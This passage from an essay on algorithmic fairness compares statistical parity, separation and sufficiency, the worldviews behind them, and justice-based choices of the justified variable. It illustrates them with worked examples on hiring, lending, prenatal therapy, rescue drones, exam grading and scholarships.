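Even so, the New York records cover only the stops that officers wrote down. The NYPD Monitor's *13th Report and Submission Letter* (2023) describes an analysis in which racial differences in frisks were no longer statistically significant after a court ordered reforms. When the analyst adjusted for undocumented stops, a gap of 8 to 14 percentage points between Black people and others reappeared for 2016 to 2019. A study of frisks also cannot show whether the stops themselves were fair. The lower weapon rate among Black and Hispanic people suggests that officers stopped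 them on weaker evidence, although this inference is tentative because of inframarginality.

Elsewhere the outcome often depends on someone's judgement, such as a supervisor's rating or an officer's decision to arrest. Sharad Goel, one of the inventors of risk-adjusted regression, favours treating similarly risky people similarly, but the abstract in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel’s two talks at Columbia next week)* warns that careless choice or measurement of the outcome can entrench the biases in the data. Where arrests stand in for crime, the first step will overestimate the risk of any group that the police arrest more readily. If judges detain members of that group more often, in line with those estimates, the second step will show no unexplained gap, because people of equal estimated risk fared equally.

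## The case for equal rates whatever the records show

One response to records that may be biased is to accept no justified variable and require statistical parity. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) calls this a "non-conservative criterion" because it makes the groups' rates equal whatever the true distribution of outcomes. The idea dates back to at least 1971, when Richard Darlington set out a criterion for educational tests that *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) matches with statistical parity for normally distributed scores.

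The usual ground for equal rates is a worldview that Friedler and colleagues call "we're all equal". It holds that the groups have the same distribution of the trait that matters for the decision, or nearly the same:

J ⊥ G.

If that is true, decisions that followed J perfectly would favour every group equally often. Any difference in rates must then come from an error somewhere between the trait and the decision, even if we don't know where the error arose or how large it is.

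### How equal rates can correct a bad record

Suppose 200 people apply for 80 jobs. Groups a and b each have one applicant at every ability from 1 to 100, but the entrance test takes 20 points off every score in group b. An employer who hires the 80 highest scorers takes 50 people from group a and 30 from group b. Ten of those hired from group a have abilities from 51 to 60, while ten people in group b with abilities from 61 to 70 are rejected. An auditor who controls for test scores would find nothing wrong, because applicants with equal scores got the same result.

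If the employer instead hires the best 40 from each group, everyone with an ability above 60 gets a job and nobody else does. The employer doesn't need to know that the test was off by 20 points, or even that the test was at fault.

Enforcing equal rates can make decisions more accurate when the records are corrupted. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) discusses experiments in which Wick and colleagues built artificial data with equal groups, corrupted it, and trained models on the result. Models trained under a fairness constraint did better on the uncorrupted data than models trained without one. Accuracy measured against the corrupted records is a poor guide, because reproducing the corruption raises a model's score. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also found that enforcing equal rates reduced unfairness by every group criterion it examined when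 the bias lay in how a feature or an outcome had been measured.

Besides equality between the groups, these results depend on the test ranking people within group b correctly. It did so in the example because it shifted all their scores by the same amount. If it had scrambled the order, equal rates would still have given group b 40 jobs, but some would have gone to the wrong people. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues made a related objection in 2012 with an employer who deliberately interviews under-qualified minority candidates to make the interview rates look fair, then hires only white candidates. Friedler and colleagues reply that the decision to check is hiring, which was unequal. That answers the objection for this employer, but not for one who actually hires carelessly from one group. Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examined the arguments of Dwork and colleagues, along with those of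 another influential paper, and judged the case against equal rates "rather weak". The careless employer does show that equal rates aren't enough for fairness, but not that they are unnecessary.

The case for equal rates also requires the groups to be equal among the people being compared, as well as in the population. Suppose two groups have 100 people each and half of each group is qualified, but half of the qualified people in group b never apply. Then 50 of the 100 applicants from group a are qualified, compared with 25 of the 75 from group b. Perfect decisions would accept 50% of group a's applicants and 33% of group b's, and equalising those rates would introduce mistakes. Favier and colleagues prove more generally that when a sample over-represents the successful members of one group but not of the other, the correct model will normally show a gap on that sample, even if the two populations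 are equal. They suspect skewed sampling in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which thousands of parents faced false accusations of fraud. The data behind the tax administration's system relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have reported foreigners more readily than Dutch people.

Records can sometimes count against the assumption of equality. Favier and colleagues give an invented dataset of 63 men and 37 women, in which the records mark 71% of the men and 27% of the women as suitable. They suppose that errors depend only on a person's sex and true suitability. Every man with a doctorate has a favourable mark and no man with only a bachelor's degree has one. Random errors would have blurred this pattern, so the men's marks are correct unless they are all reversed. Only two-thirds of the women with doctorates have a favourable mark, so errors could have marked up to a third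 of the suitable women as unsuitable. At most 41% of the women are therefore suitable, too few to match the men's 71%.

The test is useful but limited. It would fail if, for example, assessors undervalued women with doctorates in particular. Passing it also proves little. In a second invented dataset, where the records are favourable for 56% of men and 44% of women, the true rate could be the same for both sexes at any value between one-third and two-thirds.

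### Equal in ability or equal in potential

Friedler and colleagues deliberately let one axiom, "We're all equal", cover two claims. The first is that the groups really are alike in the trait. The second is that a decision-maker should treat them as alike because the differences come from things outside people's control, such as a bad neighbourhood school. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) argue in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* that the two claims differ morally even though the mathematics is the same, and they add a stage to the sequence of construct, record and decision.

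The added stage is potential, meaning what a person could become, which is fixed at birth (strictly, at conception, because social conditions already affect a fetus). Potential grows into ability, which is the construct J at the time of the decision. "Life's bias" is whatever creates differences between groups as potential grows into ability, such as unequal schools, money and connections, while measurement bias is whatever creates them when ability is recorded. Groups may be equal in potential, in ability, in both or in neither.

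*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose files record women as having repaid loans less reliably than men. One possible reason is that clerks were more lenient with men about deadlines, so a payment that was a week late may be recorded against a woman but not against a man. Another is that women are more often single parents, whose children make their expenses hard to predict. Binns treats both as unjust social structures that shouldn't count against future applicants. Hertweck and colleagues classify the clerks' leniency as measurement bias and the burden of single parenthood as life's bias.

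If lenient clerks explain the whole gap, women are as likely to repay as men, and a bank that lends to both at equal rates is correcting its own mistake. If single parenthood explains it, the files are accurate. The bank can still decide to lend at equal rates, but it should expect more women than men to default. Somebody has to bear the harm, and part of it may fall on the borrowers, since a loan that ends in default can leave a person worse off than a refusal.

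Equal potential is also much easier to believe than equal ability. It is a modest assumption for most traits and most large groups, though not all. A model that predicts physical strength, for example, would be useless if it had to rate men and women as strong equally often. Equal ability requires that unequal schooling, wealth and treatment have not affected what people can do by the time they apply, and someone who thinks a society is deeply unjust has particular reason to doubt that. If ability were equal, equal rates would simply be accurate, whereas equal potential supports equal rates only with a moral argument linking potential to present decisions.

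The bank also cannot tell from its files which claim applies. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* points out that measurement bias and historical bias leave very similar patterns in the data, although they call for different remedies. In its experiments, equal rates no longer improved everything when the bias was historical, and improving one criterion made another worse. The bank would have to look at how its clerks treated late payers to find out whether lenient clerks or costly childcare explained the difference in the records.

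If the decision-maker found out how much difference the clerks made, it could correct the files directly. Binns gives the example of a college that concludes adversity lowers one group's SAT scores by an average of 100 points, and so treats a 1500 from that group like a 1600 from another. In the hiring example above, adding 20 points to every score in group b would have produced the same 80 hires as equal rates. But adjusting scores requires knowing the size of the error, while using equal rates requires knowing that the groups are equal.

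Equal rates may even be too low for the disadvantaged group. Binns mentions that its members may be better qualified on average than everyone else, once we allow for the obstacles they faced. Equal qualification is only one hypothesis about what lies behind the records, and there is no special reason to rule out a difference in the disadvantaged group's favour.

### When decisions widen a gap

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, work out which statistical test fits which worldview. In their setting, J is the true outcome that the decision-maker would like to predict, such as reoffending, and W is its recorded version, such as rearrest. For yes-or-no traits and decisions, write

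gap(D) = |P(D = 1 | G = a) − P(D = 1 | G = b)|,

and define gap(J) and gap(W) in the same way. (For more than two categories, the gap is half the sum of the absolute differences across categories.) A decision procedure shows disparity amplification if

gap(D) > gap(J).

A real difference between the groups can thus justify a difference in decisions of the same size, but no larger.

Nobody can usually compute gap(J), so Yeom and Tschantz use the definition to sort the tests that people can compute. A worldview supports a test if, whenever the worldview is true, passing the test rules out amplification and perfectly accurate decisions pass. The results are as follows, leaving aside the case in which both worldviews are true at once:

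| Test | If the groups are equal in J | If the records are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity: D independent of G | Supported | Rules out amplification, but perfect decisions fail |
| Separation: D independent of G, given W | Allows amplification | Supported |
| Sufficiency: W independent of G, given D | Allows amplification | Allows amplification |

To see the result for separation, suppose J and D are both yes-or-no and the records are accurate. Separation then means that capable people in both groups have the same chance p of a favourable decision, and other people in both groups have the same chance q. The gap in decisions is |p − q| × gap(J), which can't be larger than gap(J). But if the groups are equally capable and the records show a difference, the same test allows a gap in decisions where there should be none.

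Sufficiency does worst. A lender might have 1,000 applicants in each group, of whom 60% in group a and 40% in group b would repay. It could approve 990 people from group a and 10 from group b, choosing them so that about 60% of the approved and 40% of the rejected would repay in both groups. This satisfies sufficiency, because each decision implies the same chance of repayment in both groups. Yet it turns a 20-point difference in repayment into a 98-point difference in approvals. A lender that wanted to be repaid would be unlikely to choose this policy, but sufficiency allows it. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks decisions are fair as long as scores mean the same thing in each group, though Hedden claimed only that this condition is necessary for fairness.

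Equal rates have a price when the groups really do differ. Yeom and Tschantz measure accuracy as the share of people whose decision matches J, averaged over the two groups so that the larger one doesn't dominate. Under equal rates,

accuracy ≤ 1 − ½ × gap(J).

A difference of 0.2 in the construct therefore caps average accuracy at 0.9. The employer in the earlier example has 60 capable applicants out of 100 in group a and 40 out of 100 in group b. Hiring 50 from each group would mean at least ten mistakes in each. Hiring 60 from each could avoid mistakes in group a but would mean at least 20 in group b. Either way, at least one decision in ten would be wrong. The cap is barely noticeable when the difference is small, since a difference of 0.02 still allows an accuracy of 0.99.

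Yeom and Tschantz acknowledge that disparity amplification is a narrow definition of discrimination. If half of each sex had the trait, a program could classify every man correctly and every woman incorrectly, and the definition would detect nothing because the rates would be equal. They intend it to be used to show that a model discriminates, not to show that a model is fair.

It also doesn't check whether the decision has anything to do with J. An employer could ignore ability altogether, hire a random 60% of group a and a random 40% of group b, and escape the charge because the real gap happens to be 20 points. A stronger version of the definition closes this loophole. It flags a procedure if

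gap(D) > ρ × (distance between the groups in J),

where the distance is the Wasserstein distance and ρ is the steepest rate at which the chance of a favourable decision changes with J. With groups of equal size, the random employer would be allowed a gap of less than one point, since capable people are only slightly more likely to be hired than others. The stronger version has its own weak spot. With a sharp cut-off, such as hiring everyone with an ability above 60, ρ is infinite and the condition permits anything, unless the auditor first puts J on a different scale.

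### A recorded gap that is partly real

Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either extreme is often true. Their intermediate worldview supposes that a fraction α of the recorded gap is real:

gap(J) = α × gap(W), with α between 0 and 1.

The matching test allows decisions to differ by up to that amount:

gap(D) ≤ α × gap(W).

If the records show a gap of 0.30 and α is 0.5, decisions may differ by 0.15. Setting α to 0 requires equal rates, and setting it to 1 allows the whole recorded gap. Allowing the whole gap assumes only that its size is right, and the records could still be wrong about which people have the trait.

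The harm from choosing the wrong α depends on the direction of the error. If the true value is 0.5 and a college uses 0, it enforces equal rates despite a real gap of 0.15, and its accuracy can't exceed 0.925. If it uses 1, it allows a gap of 0.30 in its decisions, twice what the real difference justifies. The loss of accuracy can harm people in both groups, while the excess gap harms the group that the records already understate. A college that considers one of these mistakes worse has reason to adjust α to avoid it, but it should report that preference separately from its estimate of α.

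The records can't supply α, and Yeom and Tschantz would leave it to "social research and public dialogue". Research might show how much more readily the police arrest one group for the same conduct, or how many students who take longer than six years to graduate eventually do well. Dialogue is better suited to deciding how to act on a range of estimates. If the public simply votes for an α, the number no longer describes how much of the gap is real.

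Even so, using α is better than having to choose between trusting the records completely and ignoring them. People who disagree must say how much of a recorded gap they think is real, and an answer of "about half" has definite consequences. But α can't represent a real gap larger than the recorded one. It also concerns only the size of the gap in ability, so it can't settle whether an accurately recorded gap that resulted from injustice should count.

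### The moral rule

Hertweck and colleagues try to build a rule that also covers injustice. They begin with one they find in Friedler and colleagues, which is to use equal rates if and only if there is measurement bias and the groups are equal in ability. The reasons for that rule are mathematical, so to extend it they look for a moral reason why measurement bias is wrong, and suggest one based on responsibility. A woman has no control over the clerks' leniency to men, so it shouldn't put her at a disadvantage. But people don't control the circumstances they grow up in either. If lack of control makes the woman's disadvantage unfair, it seems to make disadvantages from upbringing unfair too.

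That goes too far, because some of life's bias looks acceptable. Bedtime stories can raise a child's measured intelligence, and some cultures may read more of them than others, but many people would deny that this is an injustice. Extra medical spending on a population with a high rate of a genetic disease also treats groups unequally, and seems entirely right. Which influences are unjust depends on a theory of justice, and luck egalitarians and followers of Rawls would draw the line in different places. The rule that results is:

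Equal rates are required if and only if the groups have equal potential, and there is measurement bias or unjust life's bias.

This rule is all or nothing, which is a defect in itself. Suppose two groups have equal potential, acceptable choices account for 28 points of a 30-point gap, and a faulty test accounts for the other two. The rule would require equal rates, although fixing the test would remove only two points. Yeom and Tschantz's α works much better in this case.

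Hertweck and colleagues attack the rule from both sides, with cases that involve no measurement bias at all.

### The prenatal therapy

In their first case, a severe disorder causes great pain and an early death. Every fetus starts with the same risk, but pollution during pregnancy raises it. Mothers in the green group are poor because employers discriminate against them, so they live near chemical factories more often than mothers in the orange group. The groups are equal in potential, but an obvious injustice has made their risks unequal. A treatment before birth cures the disorder but causes migraines about once a month for life, and doctors have a test that predicts perfectly which fetuses need it.

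The rule requires doctors to treat both groups at the same rate. Suppose there are 1,000 pregnancies in each group, with 30 affected fetuses in the green group and 10 in the orange. Treating 20 in each would leave ten green children with the disorder and give ten orange children migraines from a treatment they didn't need. Treating only the 30 and 10 who need it is better for all twenty of these children. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that nobody has even a weak claim against the unequal rates, whereas anyone misdiagnosed to equalize the rates would have a strong claim.

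In this case, nobody would gain from moving away from the accurate decisions. This objection therefore differs from the usual complaint that equal rates reduce total welfare, which depends on the view that some people should lose so that others can gain more. Many philosophers reject that view.

One objection is that the therapy case is unusual because the treatment harms most of the people who might get it, while jobs and loans are good for almost anyone. Hertweck and colleagues reply that many familiar goods are somewhat like the therapy. A student may suffer at a university that is too demanding, and a prisoner who reoffends on parole returns with a worse record. The reply has some force, but the therapy case is so convincing because everyone who would be harmed by the treatment would rather not have it, while many people who would struggle in a job would still want it.

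Another objection is that efficiency alone gives the right answer here, so there is no need to appeal to fairness. The reply is that a theory of fairness should still explain why the efficient decision is also the fair one. The objection that no real test is perfect matters less, because a general rule has to hold in imagined cases too, and a single exception refutes it.

The therapy case looks different from the loan case because injustice has given the green group a greater need for treatment, which is a reason to give them more of it. In the loan case, injustice has made women less able to repay, which is a reason to lend to them less. Equal rates would therefore give more loans to women but take treatment away from the green group, though injustice has harmed both. The rule ignores this difference. A better one would have to consider who gains from a decision, and Hertweck and colleagues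 recommend research in that direction.

### The rescue drones

Their other case involves no background injustice, yet equal rates still seem right. After a flood, a computer model allocates rescue drones. Most of the orange group lives in a crowded city, and most of the green group lives in thinly populated suburbs. A drone is much more likely to find someone to save in the city, so a model that maximises rescues sends nearly all the drones there, and an orange resident becomes perhaps ten times as likely to survive as a green one.

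Hertweck and colleagues suppose that no one forced either group to live where it does, and that people have a mild, innate preference for neighbours from their own group. Thomas Schelling showed that such a preference can separate groups over time. The scenario doesn't assume equal potential or unjust life's bias, so the rule gives no reason for equal rates. But everyone needs rescue equally, and nobody deserves to drown because they live in a suburb, so Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the groups should have the same prospects.

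The obvious objection is that sending drones to the suburbs means fewer people are rescued. If each drone saves one person on average in the city, but only one drone in four saves someone in the suburbs, moving 20 drones from the city to the suburbs means 15 fewer rescues. Hertweck and colleagues accept that this matters, and propose a compromise in which the model's allocation saves somewhat fewer people but shares the chances of rescue more evenly. They admit that this case is less robust than the therapy one.

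Hertweck and colleagues want to equalise the chance of survival, which is not quite the same as equalising decisions. With those success rates, sending the same number of drones per resident to both places would still leave suburban residents with a much lower chance of rescue. Everybody in the suburbs can make this complaint, including the orange residents, so it is mainly about whether population density is an acceptable J. The case still shows that someone can reject a J without believing that it was mismeasured or that injustice produced it.

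### What survives

Both counterexamples assume accurate records, so neither weakens the original argument for correcting inaccurate ones. If the groups being compared are equal in ability and a faulty measure makes them look different, equal rates are still the right target, provided that the decision-maker can identify the right people within each group. The argument is strong in such cases, but it depends on evidence that the measure is faulty and on the assumption of equal ability, which is rarely easy to defend.

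There is also a case for equal rates when ability isn't at issue. *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (2022) considers them appropriate when the decision itself is the benefit and everyone equally deserves it. This explains the therapy case, because a treatment that harms healthy children doesn't benefit everyone. It nearly explains the drone case, where everyone equally deserves rescue but a drone overhead doesn't guarantee it. People disagree about whether everyone equally deserves most loans, jobs and university places.

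In those cases, it makes more sense to treat unequal rates as a warning than as a violation. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, argues that statistical criteria are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, but that failing one can be evidence of unfairness, depending on what else we know. A gap in lending is stronger evidence if we already have reason to think that clerks favoured men. The bank then has good reason to examine its files, and it may find a better remedy than adjusting its model. Binns suggests asking how to change the unjust structures, and the bank could start by giving women the same extra time to pay.

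## The case for letting a theory of justice choose the justified variables

The prenatal therapy and rescue drone examples both depended on who gains from a decision and who has a claim to the gain. The formula for conditional parity includes neither, and it works the same way whichever variables we choose for J. One response is to accept that the formula is morally neutral and use a theory of justice to choose J. For example, someone who thinks a good should go to the needy would compare equally needy people, while someone who thinks it should be earned would compare people who have earned it equally.

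Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) develop this view in detail in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*. Their principle, fair equality of chances, is that equally deserving people must have the same expected benefit, whatever their group. They use "deserving", marked with an asterisk, as a technical term that covers anything that justifies an inequality. A sick person, for example, can deserve treatment in this sense simply by being sick.

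### Four terms and one condition

The justifier, J, is the degree to which a person deserves the good. The principle leaves it to a theory of justice to choose whether J rests on need, contribution, responsibility or something else. The group, G, is a socially salient trait that justifies no inequality. A trait is socially salient if perceived membership affects how people deal with one another across much of social life. The benefit, U, is what a person gains or loses through the decision. Loi and colleagues call it utility, but it can be money, health or opportunity as well as happiness. Luck is anything else that affects the benefit and can't be explained by J.

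The condition is then

E(U | J = j, G = a) = E(U | J = j, G = b) for all groups a and b and every value j,

where E(U | J = j, G = a) is the average benefit among members of group a whose justifier has the value j. If the benefit is simply the favourable decision, worth 1 to everyone who gets it, the average benefit is the rate of favourable decisions and the condition is conditional statistical parity. The new parts are U, which can differ from D, and the requirement that J be a moral justification.

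Real procedures make mistakes, so their outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose a court acquits innocent defendants with odd-numbered birthdays more often than innocent defendants with even-numbered ones. Every wrongful conviction is an injustice, but Loi and colleagues don't think this pattern makes the court unfair, because birthdays don't define socially salient groups. They do think a court is unfair if it convicts 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men, even if something other than race causes the difference. They require luck to be neutral between socially salient groups, but not between individuals within a group.

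They defend this mainly by appeal to intuition, and say they offer no deeper argument for why inequality between groups matters in itself. A reader who thinks only individuals have claims will see the same kind of wrong in both courts.

The condition is also meant to be necessary for fairness but not sufficient. A lottery passes it under any J, because everyone has the same chance, though it gives a lot to people who don't deserve it. The condition also doesn't require more deserving people to get more. With need as J, a hospital that treated its healthiest patients first would pass, provided it did so equally in every group. Any objection to that hospital has to come from the theory of justice, separately from the condition.

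### The 606 exam papers

Loi and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Long. A teacher grades 606 papers, half by Buddhist students and half by Muslim students. Each paper deserves an A or a B, and the teacher sometimes gives the wrong grade.

| True quality and grade | Buddhist students | Muslim students |
|---|---|---|
| A paper, graded A | 2 | 200 |
| A paper, graded B | 100 | 1 |
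| B paper, graded A | 1 | 100 |
| B paper, graded B | 200 | 2 |

In both groups, two-thirds of the papers graded A are A papers, and two-thirds of the papers graded B are B papers. A grade is therefore equally trustworthy in both groups, so sufficiency holds. But separation fails badly, because the teacher gives an A to 2% of the Buddhists' A papers and to more than 99% of the Muslims'. Muslims also get an A on 98% of their B papers.

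Both criteria follow from fair equality of chances, with different substitutions. Let Y = 1 stand for a true A paper and D = 1 for a grade of A. If true quality is the justifier and the grade is the benefit, then J = Y and U = D, and the condition becomes

E(D | Y = y, G = a) = E(D | Y = y, G = b).

Since D is either 0 or 1, its average is the share of students who get an A, so this is separation. If the grade is the justifier and true quality is the benefit, then J = D and U = Y, which gives

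E(Y | D = d, G = a) = E(Y | D = d, G = b).

This is sufficiency. Choosing between the two criteria now means deciding what counts as a benefit and what entitles people to it, which is easier to argue about.

For the exam, separation seems clearly the right test, because students want the grade and the quality of the paper entitles them to it. The teacher fails this test. If an A is worth 1 and a B is worth 0.5, a Buddhist who writes an A paper can expect about 0.51, while a Muslim who writes a B paper can expect 0.99. Defending the teacher by sufficiency would require the backwards claim that the grade entitles a student to have written a good paper.

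A case for sufficiency is harder to find. Loi and colleagues imagine a company that lets amateurs drive a racing circuit and advises the riskier ones not to. On one view of warnings, loosely based on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's, drivers whom the company cleared to race have a strong claim to survive, and those who ignored its advice have a weaker one. The advice is then the justifier and survival is the benefit, so drivers who received the same advice should be equally likely to survive, whatever their group. Loi and colleagues admit that they chose this moral theory to get the result. Insurance is a more natural case, since people who pay the same premium have some claim to the same expected payout.

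Letting J = D at all is suspicious, because the decision-maker then produces the justification along with the decision. The imaginary lender that approved 990 people from one group and 10 from the other met sufficiency in this way. A premium or a warning can create a claim because people act on it, but a loan refusal doesn't make anyone less entitled to a loan.

### Cash to keep children in school

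Separation has awkward results too, even where the argument for it is good. In another of Loi and colleagues' examples, a city gives cash to families to keep children in school. They assume justice means giving it to all the children who would otherwise leave early and to nobody else. Leaving school is the justifier (J = Y) and the cash is the benefit (U = D), so the right criterion is separation. It requires an equal chance of cash across races among children who would leave, and also among those who would stay, for whom the money is a windfall.

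Suppose that 40 of 100 Black children and 20 of 100 white children would leave without help. The city's model correctly selects three-quarters of these children and wrongly selects a quarter of the rest.

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for cash | 45 | 35 |
| Selected, and would have left | 30 (67%) | 15 (43%) |
| Not selected | 55 | 65 |
| Not selected, and will leave | 10 (18%) | 5 (8%) |

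Separation holds exactly, but most of the white recipients didn't need the money, and among the children who missed out, Black children were more than twice as likely as white children to leave school. This looks like favouritism towards white children. Loi and colleagues accept the result. They argue that any criterion will produce something counterintuitive when the groups differ, so we need a moral reason for choosing which counterintuitive result to accept.

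That is fair if the cash counts as the benefit. But suppose the benefit is finishing school, and every child has an equal claim to it. If the cash always works, 90% of Black children and 95% of white children finish, so the city is treating Black children unfairly. Neither separation nor sufficiency would detect this, because the benefit now depends on both the child's prospects and the city's decision. Loi and colleagues expect such cases to be common, and regard separation and sufficiency as highly special criteria.

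This programme would also be hard to audit in practice, because when the cash works, a child who would have left school stays, and the auditor can't tell from school records who needed it. Loi and colleagues set aside the ways predictions change outcomes, but an auditor couldn't.

### Equal chances for groups and for individuals

Some critics find the principle too weak. According to the philosopher John Broome, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When several patients have equal claims to one kidney, it is fair to give each the same chance of getting it. Sune Holm suggested that separation and similar criteria apply this idea to predictions by giving everyone with the same claim the same chance.

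Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that these criteria equalise only ratios within groups. Most prediction programs always give the same answer for the same record, so a person's chance of a mistake is in effect either 0 or 1, even if the group's error rate is 20%. Averages can also hide differences between subgroups. Suppose a program approves 80% of deserving Black men and deserving white women, but 40% of deserving Black women and deserving white men, with equal numbers in each of the four groups. The approval rate among deserving people is then 60% for each race and each sex, but deserving Black women are approved at half the rate of deserving Black men.

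Fair equality of chances can handle the second problem, because G may be a combination of race and sex. It can't handle the first, and Loi and colleagues don't try to make it do so. They compare the prospects of a generic member of each group, and consider Broome's demand far too strong to explain the criteria that people use. To satisfy Broome, the teacher would have to give all A papers the same chance of an A, and a teacher who can't reliably recognise an A paper could guarantee that only by drawing lots among all the papers. The weaker principle is more usable, but despite its name, it doesn't guarantee equally deserving individuals the same chance. A student whose A paper was certain to get a B has no complaint under it if enough other students in the same group did well. Castro's *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* later attempted to rescue Holm's main idea.

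Fabian Beigang thinks separation is too strong. Loi and colleagues take an example from his *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (2023), in which a program makes more mistakes about one ethnic group, but only because it is biased against young people and that group is younger. Similarly, the teacher might recognise 90% of A papers by older students and 50% of those by younger students, regardless of religion. If younger students wrote 80% of the Buddhists' A papers and 20% of the Muslims', the teacher would give an A to 58% of the Buddhists' A papers and 82% of the Muslims'. Yet among students of the same age, an A paper would have the same chance of getting an A whatever the student's religion. Is this unfair to Buddhists, or only to younger students?

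Loi and colleagues answer that it is unfair to Buddhists, as long as the link between age and religion is a lasting feature of the society and not an accident of one year's class. This follows from their definition of J. Age explains the gap, but a student's youth is no reason to give an A paper a B. Controlling for age would therefore be included-variable bias.

Beigang's solution is matching, which Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, describe as building datasets in which the compared groups have similar traits. In a doctoral thesis, *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), Beigang argues that separation and predictive parity (the half of sufficiency that concerns favourable decisions) stop conflicting once matching modifies them. But somebody has to decide which traits to match on. Matching on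 age would clear the teacher of unfairness to Buddhists, and choosing J was supposed to settle whether it should. The age comparison still helps find the remedy, since it points to how the teacher reads young students' work.

### One scholarship, four theories

True quality was an easy choice of J for an exam, but for most goods the choice is more contested. Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, applied rival principles from political philosophy to one risk-assessment program to show the arguments behind different metrics. A scholarship shows more simply how much the theory matters.

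Suppose a foundation invites school leavers to submit a science project and gives a scholarship to everyone whose project meets its standard. There are 100 applicants from professional families and 100 from working-class families. All 200 worked equally hard. Teachers in poorer schools encouraged only their most gifted pupils to apply, so 80 of the working-class applicants are highly talented, compared with 50 of the others. Of the working-class applicants, 70 are poor, compared with 20 of the others. The foundation gives scholarships to 60 applicants from each group.

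| Justified variable | Applicants compared | Professional families | Working-class families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Project met the standard | 100% | 100% |
| Responsibility | Equal effort (everyone) | 60% | 60% |
| Talent and willingness | Highly talented, equal effort | 80% | 70% |
| | Less talented, equal effort | 40% | 20% |
| Need | Poor | 30% | 50% |
| | Not poor | 68% | 83% |

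If good scientific work is the contribution the foundation wants to reward, the project is J. Everyone with a good enough project got a scholarship and nobody else did, so there is no unexplained gap.

Luck egalitarians accept inequalities that result from people's choices, but not those that result from circumstances they didn't choose. For them J is whatever applicants are responsible for, which here is effort. Everyone worked equally hard, so the two groups should do equally well, and they do. A luck egalitarian would still object that less talented applicants did worse through no fault of their own. Under fair equality of chances, though, talent counts as luck, and in these figures that luck is neutral between the classes.

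John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity gives a different result. It holds that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they came from. Talent now belongs in J. At each level of talent, working-class applicants did worse, perhaps because their schools had poor laboratories. The equal totals had hidden this, because more of the working-class applicants were highly talented. (Rawls meant the principle for a society's main institutions, and combined it with a requirement that inequalities benefit the least advantaged, so it is only part of a Rawlsian verdict on one foundation.)

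The awards are again unfair when J is need, but in the opposite direction. A poor applicant from a professional family had a 30% chance of an award, compared with 50% for a poor applicant from a working-class family.

The same 120 scholarships are fair by two theories, unfair to working-class applicants by a third, and unfair to the children of professionals by a fourth. None of these results comes from a statistical error. The purpose of the scholarship may settle some of the disagreement, since need is an obvious J for a hardship fund but an odd one for a science prize. But foundations often have mixed purposes, and their donors and applicants may disagree about them.

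### Patterns other than equality

So far, we have assumed that people with equal claims must receive equal benefits on average. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, drop that assumption. They call J the "claim differentiator" because it separates people with different moral claims to a benefit. J is one of four choices they set out, along with how to measure the benefit, which groups to compare, and what pattern the benefits should follow. Statistical parity results from choosing no claim differentiator, counting the favourable decision as equally good for everyone, and requiring equality.

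Equality has a well-known drawback, which philosophers call levelling down. It can be achieved by making one group worse off without making the other any better off, or even by making both worse off. Suppose the foundation takes talent as its J and considers three ways of spending next year's budget. Equalising the groups' chances requires expensive extra interviews, which leaves less money for scholarships. The chances for highly talented applicants would be these:

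| Plan | Professional families | Working-class families |
|---|---|---|
| Extra interviews | 70% | 70% |
| Some extra interviews | 80% | 75% |
| No extra interviews | 95% | 68% |

An egalitarian picks the first plan. A follower of maximin, the rule of making the worst-off group as well off as possible, picks the second, because it gives the worse-off group its highest chance, 75%. Prioritarians add up the benefits but give extra weight to the worse-off group. If that group's chances count double, the third plan wins with a score of 231 (2 × 68 + 95), against 230 for the second. If they count triple, the second plan wins. Someone who wants only a minimum chance for every group, say 65%, can accept any of the three.

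A J that justifies inequality between people with different claims doesn't settle how to treat people with the same claim. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who believes that equal contributors ideally deserve equal rewards, but would accept some inequality among them if equality required levelling down. That position seems reasonable.

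The same paper applies the four choices to a bank, using a German credit dataset. Imaginary representatives of the borrowers value a loan at 10 for someone who repays it and −5 for someone who defaults. They value a refusal at −1 for someone who would have repaid and 0 for anyone else. The representatives decide that only people who will repay have a claim, and that the bank should follow maximin. The fairness score of a lending rule is therefore the average benefit to men who would repay or to women who would repay, whichever is lower. Of 40,804 combinations of lending thresholds, the fairest gave a loan to everyone who would repay, scoring the maximum of 10. The bank would have lost money under that rule, and under most of the others for which neither profit nor fairness could be raised without lowering the other. A few rules combined high fairness scores with a profit.

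Because the representatives' choice of J limits the comparison to people who repay, the −5 for defaulters drops out of the score, and a rule that pushed thousands of people into debt could still score perfectly. By the representatives' own figures, a loan does an applicant more good than a refusal only if the chance of repayment is above about 31%. Someone who thinks a bank owes something to the people it harms should want a wider J.

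Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), who had all worked on the claim differentiator, raise a more basic difficulty in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* Theories of justice mostly concern individuals, while these criteria compare group averages. A maximin rule for groups can raise the worse-off group's average without helping its poorest members. They now think that a theory of justice describes the ideal distribution among individuals, and that group comparisons should check whether departures from that ideal fall more heavily on some groups than on others. The theory still has a role in choosing J, but a distribution can pass a group test without being just.

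### Where J gets its authority

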